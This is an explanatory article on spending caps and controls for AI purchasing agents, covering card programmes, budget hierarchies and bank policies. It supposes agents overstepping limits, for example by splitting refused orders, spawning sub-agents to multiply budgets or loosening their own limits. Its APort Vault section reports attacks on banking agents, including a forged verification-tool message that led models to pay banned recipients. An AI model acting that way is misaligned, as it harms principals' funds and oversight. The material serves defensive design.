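The reserve is the best choice here, provided the agent can use it only once before the owner renews it. If it refilled automatically, a faulty agent could declare one emergency after another. The seller must also offer something small enough for the reserve to cover. A factory can't rent a replacement circuit board by the hour, so its agent would need an approved supplier or a person on duty.

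Partial release can also soften a freeze. In September 2026, Singapore's parliament gave the police power to have banks restrict the accounts of suspected mules, people whose accounts scammers use to move stolen money. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that Members of Parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their accounts. According to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from* (2026), people with restricted accounts can still get money for daily expenses. A principal who suspects that an agent has gone wrong could similarly block new purchases but continue paying for the services that keep the business open.

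### Why an agent's claim of urgency is weak evidence

Scammers rely on urgency because it discourages people from checking, so letting an agent skip the limit by marking a payment as urgent would be risky, though simpler. Binar explains the EU's planned waiting period as a way to give victims time to think when fraudsters pressure them into raising their limits. An agent may have no reason to panic, but it can still believe a message that the server will lose all its data unless someone pays a certain company within ten minutes.

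A payment over the limit can be more likely to be fraudulent if the agent calls it urgent. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 payments over the limit are fraudulent. The agent calls 90 of those 100 urgent because the scammer told it they were, but it calls only 30% of the honest ones urgent.

| | Marked urgent | Not marked urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
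| Share fraudulent | 2.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

An urgent payment is then about three times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment over the limit. The exact figures will vary, but urgent payments are riskier than average whenever fraudulent requests claim urgency more often than honest ones do. Most urgent payments in this example are still honest, so refusing them all would also be a mistake.

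The solution is to look for evidence that a scammer can't easily produce by writing to the agent. In the server example, a separate monitoring service can try to load the shop's website every minute and report any failure to the person on duty. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that report. If the site loads normally, there is no emergency, even if the agent has read that there is one.

Even a real outage doesn't justify every payment. An attacker could knock the shop offline, then offer the agent a replacement server. The monitoring service would correctly report the outage, but the money would go to the attacker. So the person on duty also needs to check the seller and the price, unless the owner approved them before the emergency. That check is worth a person's time for a $900 payment, but not for a two-cent one.

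### Who may raise the limit

Every exception depends on someone having the power to change a limit, and a thief who gains that power can largely ignore the limit. *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes two such thefts from cash machines in 2012 and 2013. Intruders broke into the computer systems of companies that processed prepaid debit cards for banks, raised the balances on a set of accounts, and effectively removed the withdrawal limits. They then sent the card data and PINs to accomplices around the world, who copied the data onto cards and took them to cash machines.

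In the first theft, on 22 December 2012, the accomplices made more than 4,500 withdrawals in about 20 countries and took roughly $5 million from accounts at the National Bank of Ras Al-Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates. The second, in February 2013, used accounts at the Bank of Muscat in Oman. In about ten hours, people in 24 countries made around 36,000 withdrawals, or about one a second, and took about $40 million. The indictment contained only allegations, but a court later sentenced members of the New York group, and the U.S. Department of Justice then stated that they had withdrawn almost $2.8 million in the city.

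The cash machines paid out because the records showed money in the accounts and no withdrawal limit. Prepaid cards normally hold a fixed sum, which would have capped the loss even without a withdrawal limit, but the intruders could change the balances too. Two safeguards in the same system protect against a mistake in one of them, but not against someone who controls the system.

For an agent, this means separating the authority to spend from the authority to change limits. Besides resetting the total, an agent could loosen a limit by approving a new payee, widening the list of permitted categories or changing the phone number that receives alerts. An agent with access to the principal's email might also be able to reset the password for the card provider's website. The principal should therefore manage limits from an account that the agent can't reach, even through a password reset.

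Brazil's uneven timing is a good model for changes to those limits. A cut takes effect at once because it can only reduce a loss, so even the agent could safely be allowed to make one. An increase waits 24 hours while the provider tells the principal about it through another channel. Suppose a thief gets into the settings of a card with a limit of $500 in any 24 hours and raises the limit to $50,000. During the wait, the thief can still take only $500. If the principal sees the alert and cancels the change in that time, the higher limit never takes effect. The wait doesn't have to delay urgent actions if the principal has already set aside a small reserve for them.

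There should also be a ceiling that nobody can raise through the same system. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside money that, Gan explains, nobody can reach digitally. A thief who takes over the customer's online banking and removes every limit still can't transfer that money. A principal can get similar protection by keeping only $2,000 in the account behind an agent's card and the rest at a bank the agent can't access. Automatic top-ups would defeat the purpose, because the agent could then draw on the second account through the first.

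## Spending spread over many cards, payees or agents

Most spending caps apply to a single card, so they don't limit what a company's agents can lose together. If a company runs 50 agents, each with a card capped at $100 a day, and all 50 malfunction, they can spend $5,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. The company can limit the combined loss to $2,000 by keeping only that amount in the account that funds the cards.

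If each of *m* separate keys has a cap of C, total spending can reach *m* × C in every window. From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, 50 keys capped at $100 each allow $15,000 in total if the cap applies to any 24-hour period, and $20,000 if it resets at midnight.

Fifty employees with $100 cards create the same maximum loss as fifty agents with $100 each, but the employees would hardly ever all misspend on the same day. Copies of one agent might, because a planted message or a bad update that misleads one copy can mislead the rest. Suppose each of the fifty agents has a 1% chance on any day of wrongly spending its whole $100. The average loss is $50 a day whether or not the agents fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail on the same day is about one in 7,000. If they always fail together, the company loses $5,000 about once every hundred days.

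### Widening the key

Stripe can total spending across all of a cardholder's cards. The company could put the 50 cards under one cardholder, keep the $100 cap on each card and add a $1,500 daily cap on the cardholder. If it registered every agent as a separate cardholder, it would lose the shared total.

Stripe also carries a card's spending over to its replacement. If an agent has spent $400 of a $500 daily limit when its owner replaces the card, the new card has $100 left for the day. Without this rule, an agent with permission to order replacements could reset its spending count by ordering a new card. The rule applies across a chain of replacements but not to additional cards, which start with no spending counted against them unless the cardholder has a limit too.

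Counter lag is a bigger problem for a shared total than for a single card. If each of the 50 agents makes one $100 payment within Stripe's 30-second lag, all the payments can go through and the company can spend $5,000 despite the $1,500 cap, even though no agent is unusually fast. The company can prevent this by having one server reserve money for every payment, or by keeping only $1,500 in the balance behind the cards.

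Merchants use different keys because they want to catch one thief using many people's cards. In a PayPal guide, *How to help protect your business against carding attacks*, Garza (2025) suggests counting payments by internet address, billing address, device or BIN (the opening digits of a card number, which identify its issuer). Each key misses some fraud, and keys that group more payments together can block more legitimate ones.

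| Key | What it adds together | What it misses | Who else it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Payments on one card | The same buyer's other cards | Nobody, unless people share the card |
| Cardholder | All of one cardholder's cards | Other cardholders working for the same principal | The cardholder's other agents |
| Device or internet address | Many cards used from one place | A thief who changes machines | Other customers on the same server |
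| BIN | Many cards from one issuer | Cards from other issuers | Honest holders of similar cards |
| Merchant | Every card used at one shop | The same attack at other shops | The shop's honest customers |
| Funding account | Every card that draws on the account | Other accounts, and purchases on credit | Every agent that the account pays for |

### When one agent uses up everyone's budget

If the company removes the individual caps and keeps only the shared $1,500, one faulty agent can spend it all by 9:05 a.m., and the other 49 can buy nothing until the next day. The loss is smaller than $5,000, but the company also loses a day's work.

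Giving each agent a fixed allowance of $30 prevents this, because 50 allowances of $30 add up to $1,500. But it also stops an agent that spends $10 on most days from spending the $80 it occasionally needs.

Keeping both caps works better if the agents' busy days don't coincide. Suppose each of 50 agents spends $20 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $20. If their spending is independent, the total averages $1,000 with a standard deviation of 20 × √50, or about $141. Three standard deviations above the average is roughly $1,424, so a $1,500 cap would rarely interrupt legitimate work. It would interrupt much more of that work if every agent had to renew software licences on the same day.

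The $100 caps then limit how much of the shared budget a faulty agent can take. If *k* agents each waste $100, the rest have 1,500 − 100*k* dollars left and need about 20 × (50 − *k*). With six faulty agents, $900 remains and the other 44 need $880. With seven, $800 remains and the other 43 need $860. So on an average day, the company can absorb six faulty agents before the others run short.

### Attacks spread over many cards

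Card testers may use each card only once, which makes limits on individual cards almost useless. If a thief tests 10,000 cards with a $1 payment each, every issuer sees small payments well within its caps, but the merchant may see 10,000 payments from a few devices.

Garza describes how Weee!, an online Asian supermarket, cut the number of times an account could try to add a card in 24 hours from ten to three. Testing 10,000 cards in a day would then take 3,334 accounts instead of 1,000. The lower limit helps only if accounts are hard to create. Fraudsters often create new email addresses to get around velocity rules, so PayPal also looks for bursts of new addresses. A principal has the same problem if its agents can create more agents, each with a new allowance.

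When a thief guesses card numbers from one issuer's range at a hundred shops, each shop may notice little, but the card network can detect the pattern because it handles payments from all of them. Visa's Account Attack Intelligence system analyses every online or other remote payment on Visa's network to find the merchants and card-number ranges (BINs) under attack. According to Visa, the system can analyse up to 182 features of a payment in a millisecond. It produces a two-digit risk score, and Visa classes scores of 95 to 99 as very high risk. This is a velocity check on a very wide key, and an issuer can use the score to decline a suspicious payment without blocking a whole range of cards.

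Visa also sets thresholds for merchants and their acquirers, currently through the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (Visa, 2025). The program has two monthly thresholds for enumeration: 300,000 suspected attempts and 20% of a merchant's authorisation requests. Both include declined attempts, which matter because most guesses fail. A merchant with a million requests in a month, 300,000 of them guesses, reaches both thresholds. A thief who makes 10,000 attempts at each of 100 merchants makes a million attempts in total, but no merchant reaches 300,000.

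The programme tracks ordinary fraud across each merchant and across each acquirer's whole portfolio. Visa adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes on remote payments and divides the total by the number of settled payments. Since April 2026, the limit has been 1.5%, down from 2.2%, for merchants in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region with at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. For an acquirer's portfolio, Visa calls 0.5% "above standard" and 0.7% "excessive". If every merchant in a large portfolio is at 1%, the acquirer is over the "excessive" threshold even though each merchant is within its own limit. The acquirer then has a reason to deal with a problem that wouldn't show up in any single merchant's figures.

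According to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a merchant over the enumeration threshold faces a fee of $8 for each further dispute or fraud report after more than one breach in 12 months. Networks may also block payments from a merchant's site when thieves test too many cards there, which can hurt honest customers.

Network-wide monitoring seems to help. Visa (2026) reported that enumeration rose 35% in the year to the first half of 2026, while fraud losses on the affected accounts fell 21.4%. Losses per attempt therefore fell about 42%. Visa credits its operations centre, which blocked three times as many enumeration payments as in the previous six months. Issuers and merchants were also improving their defences over the same period, so the blocking may not explain the whole fall. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) had reported a smaller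 fall in enumeration losses, of 16%, for the second half of 2025.

None of this monitoring enforces a principal's budget. If the company's 50 agents use cards from three issuers, each issuer sees only part of the spending, and the network has no reason to flag $5,000 of ordinary purchases. The company has to add up the payments itself or fund all the cards from one account.

### Splitting one purchase into several

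US government departments give staff cards for small purchases that don't need the full procedure for larger contracts. The usual ceiling has been $15,000 per purchase since October 2025, according to *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from GSA SmartPay, the government's card programme. Departments can set lower limits. An official who needs $20,000 of laptops could avoid the full procedure by placing two orders of $10,000.

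The US Army's rule against this, *Split Purchases*, defines a split as "the intentional breaking down of a known requirement" to stay within a limit. The requirement is the total quantity and price that the buyer knows about at the time of purchase. The rule gives examples of splits that different kinds of limit would miss:

- One cardholder buys from the same merchant several times in a day, which gets around a limit on each payment.
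- One cardholder buys similar items from several merchants, which would also get around a limit on each merchant.
- One cardholder spreads the purchases over a longer period, which would get around a daily limit.
- Several cardholders with the same supervisor buy the same item within a short time, which gets around a limit on each card.
- A department pays monthly for a service when it already knows that the yearly total exceeds the ceiling.

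The Army's rule in effect groups purchases by requirement, which also protects honest buyers. In one example, a cardholder receives a request for $6,000 of goods on Monday and orders them. On Wednesday the same customer asks for another $5,000 worth from the same seller. These are two requirements, because the cardholder didn't know about the second when placing the first order. But a cardholder who saves up requests and orders once a day has to treat that day's requests as one requirement.

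Payment records can't show whether three payments of $400 met one need for $1,200 or three unrelated needs, so an auditor has to find out what the buyer knew and when. That could be easier when the buyer is an agent, if the principal's software gives each request a task number before the agent starts shopping and attaches that number to every payment. Twelve chairs at $100 each then count as one $1,200 purchase, even if the agent buys them from four sellers.

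An agent may also split a purchase without trying to deceive anyone. For example, an agent that needs approval for anything above $500 may have a $1,200 order refused and then try three $400 orders, because smaller orders have worked before. It is hard to say whether this counts as "intentional", but a rule that adds up spending across the task applies either way. The second order would bring the task's total to $800, so the software asks the principal for approval before letting it through.

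Splitting a payment gets around limits on single payments but not limits on totals. The fraud detectors that Srivastava and Paul tested flagged only about half of the sessions with split payments and none of those where an agent kept changing payees, which is a strong reason to rely on totals. If totals are kept per task, the agent must not be able to choose task numbers freely, because it could then open a new task with a full budget whenever it reached a limit. Payments without a task number could count against a small general allowance.

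An agent with $100 to spend on a task can sign up for a $90-a-month service and appear to be within its budget, but if the contract lasts a year, it costs $1,080. The software should count the full cost of the contract when the agent signs it.

### Budgets for principals, agents and tasks

The company can combine these keys in a hierarchy, with one budget for everything its agents spend, a smaller one for each agent and another for each task. The task budget can cap total spending over the task's lifetime, while the others renew daily.

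| Level | Budget | Already spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, for all agents | $1,500 a day | $1,250 | $250 |
| Purchasing agent | $400 a day | $220 | $180 |
| Task: replace the office chairs | $300 in total | $90 | $210 |

The largest payment the agent can make for chairs is $180, the smallest amount in the last column. As with a single limit, the software has to check all three budgets and reserve the money in one step.

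Sub-agents make the hierarchy more important. An agent working on a large job may start other agents to handle parts of it. If each sub-agent gets its own $100 limit, the same as its parent's, an agent that starts ten of them raises the total limit from $100 to $1,100. Limiting the number of levels of sub-agents doesn't solve this. If every agent starts three more, five levels of sub-agents bring the total to 364 agents, which can spend $36,400 between them.

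A parent therefore has to give its sub-agents part of its own budget instead of a copy of it. If the parent has a budget B, spends *s* itself and gives its sub-agents shares *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the rule is:

*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ B

The same rule applies when a sub-agent divides its share further. The amount each agent spends plus the amount it hands out can't exceed the budget it received, so all the agents together can't spend more than the first one received.

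*AESP* (Wang, 2026) applies this rule to agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The system accepts a new sub-agent only if it can reserve the sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget. It also deducts each of the sub-agent's payments from the parent's budget. By default, delegation can go five levels deep. A sub-agent can't have powers that its parent lacks. Payments that need approval go to the human principal, because a parent agent can't approve them.

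Fixed shares can leave money unused. Suppose a parent agent with $100 gives five sub-agents $20 each. Four need only $5 each, but the fifth needs $25 and the software refuses its payment, even though the whole job would cost $45. The parent agent could instead let each sub-agent spend up to $40 from a common $100. The fifth sub-agent can then finish, but three faulty ones could use up the whole budget. A compromise is to give out small shares and keep some money back for top-ups. When sub-agents finish, they should return what they haven't used, keeping only enough to cover any charge that could still increase.

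How a system combines limits can also undermine the hierarchy. Wang's system approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies allows it, whereas most card controls apply the strictest limit. An agent with an everyday policy of $100 a day and an emergency policy of $1,000 a day can therefore spend $1,000, unless the emergency policy has other conditions. Wang relies on the principal not to issue policies that are too broad. The system also keeps a separate total for each digital currency and doesn't convert between them, so limits of $100 a day in each of two dollar-backed currencies allow $200 a day in total.

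### Knowing which agent is paying

A hierarchy works only if the software can identify the agent making each payment and that agent's parent. In Wang's system, the principal uses a cryptographic key to sign a certificate for every agent. The certificate contains the agent's public key, its powers, its largest permitted payment, an expiry date and a fingerprint of its spending policy. An agent can't give itself a new identity with a new budget, because it can't produce the principal's signature.

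If every sub-agent needed its own signature, an agent that starts 200 short-lived sub-agents a day would need 200 signatures a day. It is simpler to let such sub-agents pay under the parent's identity. The principal then can't tell from the payment record which sub-agent made a mistake, but the parent's cap still covers them all.

Copies are safe under the same arrangement as long as they share one running total. If two servers each run a copy of an agent and keep separate totals, the copies can spend $200 under a $100 cap. Wang's system keeps the totals and the signing keys in a separate process, where the agent can request a payment but can't change the totals. Wang acknowledges that this protection disappears if the agent can reach the signing functions some other way. The system also can't detect a buying agent and a selling agent working together, because it checks each agent separately.

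It is uncertain how often such a system would interfere with legitimate payments. Wang hypothesises that it will block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or referring to a person no more than 5% of legitimate ones. At 5%, 50 agents each making 20 legitimate payments a day would have 50 of those 1,000 payments blocked or referred.

Identity is harder to track when an agent hires another party's agent. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the question is then whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate. A budget can only partly ensure this. If a company's agent pays an outside research agent $50, the company can't lose more than $50, whatever the outside agent does next. But if the company bans purchases from a particular data seller, the ban covers only the company's own payments, so the research agent may still buy from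 that seller.

A company that can't yet identify its agents reliably can still cap the account that funds them, since the cap covers every payment from that account, whoever makes it. The cap doesn't cover purchases on credit, so an agent that opens an account with a cloud provider can run up $3,000 in charges before the first monthly bill arrives, while its card total stays at zero. To limit that spending, the company would need a separate cap with the provider or a rule that its agents can't open such accounts.

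## The limits payment firms now place on AI agents

By late 2026, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard, Google and Walmart had all launched or announced ways for a principal to give an agent its own card, credential or profile with limits attached, instead of an everyday card number. Most of these limits restrict how much the agent can spend and where. Public descriptions seldom mention a limit on how many payments it can make.

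### Stripe's cards for agents

Stripe lets a business give each agent its own virtual card. A company that wants an agent to book travel can create a card that stops working after one use, or one that stays open with a spending cap. Stripe's sample settings for a travel-booking agent accept charges only from airlines and hotels. Another sample limits a card to $100 per payment and $1,000 a month. The company can also label the card with the agent's name, the order number and the intended merchant.

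When the agent tries to pay, Stripe sends the company's server the amount, the merchant's name, category and location, and the labels on the card. The server has two seconds by default to approve or decline the payment. Stripe suggests checking that the merchant suits the task, that the amount fits the budget and that nothing matches a known fraud pattern. It also suggests checking whether the agent has attempted an unusual number of payments in a short time.

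The company has to write that velocity check itself. A single-use card limits the agent to one payment, but for a card that stays open, Stripe's spending limits have no field for the number of payments. The server could record the time of each request and count the earlier ones from the past hour. If there are five, it could alert someone and let the payment through, or decline every further payment.

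If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe falls back on the card's default rules. The company's count of payments then has no effect, though the limits stored at Stripe still apply. Suppose the server allows five payments an hour on a card limited to $1,000 a month, and then crashes. If the default is to approve, a faulty agent can make 1,000 payments of $1, but its spending stops at about $1,000, plus whatever gets through during the counter lag. If the default is to decline, the agent can't pay for anything until the server recovers. Approving by default may be reasonable for an agent that buys cheap data, but it is a bad choice for a company that relies on the server to check payees, because payments would go through without that check.

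Stripe also suggests using agents to manage cards. These agents can search past payments for unfamiliar merchants, freeze a card, request a larger budget and, on accounts with the right access, create new cards. A company should not let its shopping agent create cards or change limits.

### What Google, the card networks and Walmart offer

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a shared format for mandates. It can record a price limit, preferred merchants and whether the purchase must be refundable, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An Intent Mandate contains the user's instructions, such as to buy returnable running shoes for under $100. A Cart Mandate confirms a particular purchase, such as one pair at $85 from a named shop. The user can approve that purchase or let the agent complete it under the original instructions. Both mandates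 are cryptographically signed, so they can later serve as evidence of what the user authorised.

A signed mandate doesn't stop a payment by itself, so a firm has to compare the purchase with the mandate before the money moves. The credential provider, which supplies the card or account that the agent pays with, could do this. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reports that OnePay, a payment company linked to Walmart, has become a credential provider. OnePay will help agents define users' spending limits, merchant restrictions and "reuse controls", which would presumably stop an agent from using one permission repeatedly.

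According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires a platform where users order through agents to register with it, authenticate each user's instruction, keep records, and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. If a user allows $200 for concert tickets, the platform has to stop the agent from spending more. Because the controls follow the user's instruction, an agent may have no cap on how often it can pay unless the user or the platform adds one.

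Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, an agent signs its request to a merchant, and the merchant checks the signature to confirm that the request is authentic and unaltered. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes a similar check on the token that identifies the customer. These checks help a merchant tell a trusted agent from an impostor, but they don't stop a trusted agent from placing the same order repeatedly.

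Mastercard released a virtual card for agents in September 2026. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can limit the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. Visa was still deploying its own product, Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to the trade publication Digital Transactions, Mastercard identifies each agent before letting it use the network, and its framework can make cart contents and transaction limits visible. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. A common identity could eventually make it easier to add up one agent's payments across both networks.

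Walmart is unusual because the shop itself applies the limit. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles in October, and Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026) gave November as the planned launch date. Customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit they set, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). They can also revoke the agent's access. Walmart can refuse an order before any payment request reaches the issuer, but it can't count what the agent spends at other shops.

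| Programme | Limit per payment | Cumulative limit | Limit on number of payments | Who sets the limits | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Yes | Yes | One payment on a single-use card, otherwise only if the business adds a limit | The business | Stripe, plus the business's server for its own checks |
| Google's AP2 | Price limit on a purchase | Possible through a provider such as OnePay | None named, though reuse controls may act as one | The user | Whichever firm checks the mandate before payment |
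| Visa | Depends on the user's instruction | Depends on the user's instruction | None named | The user | The platform |
| Mastercard | Spending cap of unspecified type | Spending cap of unspecified type | None named | The cardholder | Probably the issuer or Mastercard |
| Walmart | Spending cap of unspecified type | Spending cap of unspecified type | None named | The customer | Walmart |

The published descriptions of the Mastercard and Walmart spending limits don't make clear whether the limits apply to each purchase or to the total. If a customer sets a $100 limit and it applies to each order, the agent can place ten $90 orders and spend $900. If it applies to the total, Walmart should refuse the second order.

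### Why frequency caps are harder to add

Checking a price limit takes less information than checking a frequency cap. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, distinguishes limits on a single transaction from rules that depend on past activity, such as rate limits and cumulative caps. A shop can check a $100 price limit by reading the mandate, but it can't check a limit of five payments an hour because it doesn't know what the agent has bought elsewhere. An issuer or wallet provider that handles all the agent's payments could count them.

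If a cumulative cap works properly, adding a frequency cap doesn't reduce the most the agent can spend. It does give the principal more time to notice a fault, and it limits how many orders someone may have to cancel. A frequency cap matters far more if the only other limit is on the size of each payment, since nothing else then restricts the total.

Zhang and colleagues argue that card networks are poorly suited to frequent small payments because each payment needs its own authorisation. Agents may therefore make such payments from blockchain wallets instead. Some of these wallets check each payment against the owner's rules before approving it, and the rules can include a rate limit and a cap on total spending.

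### Testing a check outside the model

A principal could tell an agent never to spend more than $500 or pay an unknown company. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested how well agents follow such instructions when people try to talk them out of it, and whether a separate check works better.

The attacks came from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. People chatted with an agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send money it shouldn't. The contest produced 4,371 usable attacks across five levels, each with its own payment policy.

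| Level | Payments the policy allowed | Attacks | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000, to anyone | 709 | None |
| 2 | Up to $2,500, to three approved recipients | 938 | None |
| 3 | Up to $500, to one approved recipient, with per-payment and daily caps | 578 | $500 |
| 4 | Up to $1,000, to one approved recipient, with caps, an audit code and protection against duplicates | 1,293 | $1,000 |
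| 5 | None | 853 | $5,000 |

Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 AI models from eight developers, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the full sequence. In half of the planned tests, the bank carried out any transfer the model requested. In the other half, ordinary software first checked each request against the level's policy and blocked any that broke a rule.

The main results come from Levels 2 to 4, where the policy allowed some recipients and banned the rest. Without the check, the models paid a banned recipient in 140 of 76,842 tests, or about one in 550. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297. Uchibeke tested 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay method both with and without the check, and the models paid a banned recipient in 105 of them without it and in none with it.

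The 140 payments trace back to 24 of the 790 contest sessions at those levels, and one session accounts for 67 of them. In the most successful trick, the attacker forged a message from the bank's verification tool saying that it had approved the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, this trick produced 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 tests and worked on seven of the 14 models.

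The forged receipt shows why a limit should be enforced outside the model. A model's actions depend on the text it receives, and an attacker can write some of that text. The separate check ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the approved list, so the forged receipt had no effect on it. Even without an attacker, a spending cap shared by several copies of an agent needs an outside system to track the total.

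A principal who skipped the check and relied on one of the five models that never paid a banned recipient at Levels 2 to 4 would be taking a risk. At Level 1, where recipients were unrestricted, the models' willingness to pay varied widely but didn't predict which of them would later pay a banned recipient. A developer can also change a model, and a new attacker can find a trick that nobody used in the contest. The check had no failures in the contest, but its true failure rate may not be zero. Treating each contest session as one independent trial, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on that rate at 0.38% of sessions.

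The benchmark is much better evidence for payee lists than for spending caps. At Levels 2 to 4, the check blocked 187 transfer requests, of which 148 named a banned recipient and only 13 exceeded a limit. With the check in place, the models made only six transfer requests at Level 3, so that level's daily cap was barely tested. The headline figure of 140 also counts only payments to banned recipients, which excludes oversized payments to approved ones.

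Level 5 tests only the guard, because the instructions told the model to attempt transfers and said a guard would intercept them. Without the guard, money moved in 5,362 of 22,320 tests. With it, all 9,385 requests were blocked. Those requests came from 4,960 tests, so the models often tried again after a refusal.

Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, but released most of the data and the scoring code so others can recount the results. The policy software in the test also required an audit code at Level 4, a requirement the company's public version doesn't enforce. Every request in the benchmark came from an attack, so it can't measure how often the check would block honest payments. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's earlier work, which would fit easily within Stripe's two-second limit.

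A note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also separates forming an intention to pay from authorising the payment, and lists "architectural separation of decision making and execution" among ways to reduce risk. Where a check sits affects whether an agent can avoid it. APort's software sits between the model and its payment tool, so an agent that also knew the card number could avoid the check by typing the number into a shop's website. The card issuer's limit would still apply, because the shop has to request authorisation.

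### JPMorgan blocks agents that use customers' card numbers

Banks can also refuse agents' payments altogether. On 13 November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with card numbers that customers had given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The Turkish newspaper Gazete Oksijen's *'Satın al' demenize gerek yok* (2026) attributes JPMorgan's caution to security and fraud risks.

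Giving an agent an ordinary card number is risky. If the customer has $8,000 of unused credit, a faulty agent could spend all of it, whereas a single-use card with a $100 cap limits the loss to about $100. The bank may also struggle to tell the customer's agent from a thief's software, and it has no mandate against which to check the purchase.

Every payment blocked this way is a false positive if the customer wanted the agent to make it. The customer can switch to a card from another bank, and then the block has only moved the risk to that bank without reducing it. According to PYMNTS, Stripe lets agents buy with a one-time virtual card, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs more to accept. A capped card lets the agent keep buying, but the merchant pays part of the cost.

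The banks differ less over payments from bank accounts. *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in October that the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had also stopped outside agents from moving customers' funds, but let them read account information. Citigroup and Bank of America appear to tolerate card payments by agents but not transfers. This distinction is sensible because transfers are harder to reverse.

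JPMorgan's card block may also be temporary. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) cited a report that the bank was in talks with leading technology firms to let their agents use its cards. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase listed the controls it wants for agents, including a defined identity, delegated authority, only the permissions the job needs, and enforcement while the agent is running. A pasted card number provides none of these controls. Some shops also restrict agents. The Straits Times reports that Amazon blocks third-party shopping agents, whereas Walmart allows them.

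### Within the limit but outside the authority

An agent can stay within a spending limit and still buy something the principal didn't want. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller, the purchase falls outside that approval.

Suppose the renewal costs $1,200, the other seller charges $900, and the agent's card has a $1,500 limit and works only at software companies. The $900 payment passes both restrictions and seems to save $300. But the company may have checked the first supplier's security and negotiated terms with it, and nobody has checked the second. Lowering the limit to $1,000 would make things worse, because the card would decline the approved renewal but still allow the $900 purchase.

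Zhang and colleagues use the term "misuse under valid authorization" for this kind of problem, in which the credential is genuine and the amount is allowed but the purchase is wrong.

One could reply that a payee list would block the $900 purchase because the seller isn't on it. A company could build such a list with Stripe by labelling each card with its permitted merchant and having the server compare the label with the merchant's name. In Stripe's example, the label is "supplier_acme" but the merchant appears in the payment request as "Acme Supplies", so software that required an exact match would decline a legitimate payment.

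A payee list also doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing from an approved supplier. The agent might sign up for three years instead of one, or renew a product that nobody uses. In *APort Vault*, 25,370 tests with the check switched on ended in a payment to an approved recipient, although all of them began with an attacker's message. Uchibeke didn't try to judge which of those payments had a legitimate purpose.

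A mandate for a specific task can be much more precise. It might allow one payment of up to $1,200 to a named supplier for a one-year renewal of 20 licences, before the end of the month. American Express is designing its agent payments this way. One of its executives told Tearsheet, a trade publication, that the company's system treats a cardholder's intent as something to evaluate and enforce, alongside spending limits and merchant preferences.

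Whoever enforces such a mandate has to know what is in the cart. Stripe's sample request gives the merchant and the amount but no list of items, so the server could confirm the supplier and the price but not the number of licences. AP2's Cart Mandate and the cart contents in Mastercard's framework could provide this information if the firm approving the payment receives them before it does so.

Precise mandates are also hard to write. Michael Lozanoff of J.P. Morgan Payments gave Tearsheet the example of an agent told to "reorder office supplies". If the usual paper is out of stock, the agent might choose a more expensive brand to avoid a delay, or wait for the cheaper one. Either could be what the principal wanted. A mandate that named the brand would block substitutions the principal would have approved as well as unwanted ones.

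The principal can deal with this by requiring approval only when a purchase would depart from the mandate. If an agent makes 200 purchases a month and 5% of them need a new supplier or a substitute product, someone has to review ten purchases instead of 200. Companies already take this kind of care with outgoing payments. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming call.

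Many consumers would rather approve every purchase. Sataua cites a survey, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, under conditions set in advance. A velocity limit matters less for the other shoppers, because the agent can't pay faster than they can approve, but the limit would still help if they began approving purchases without checking them.

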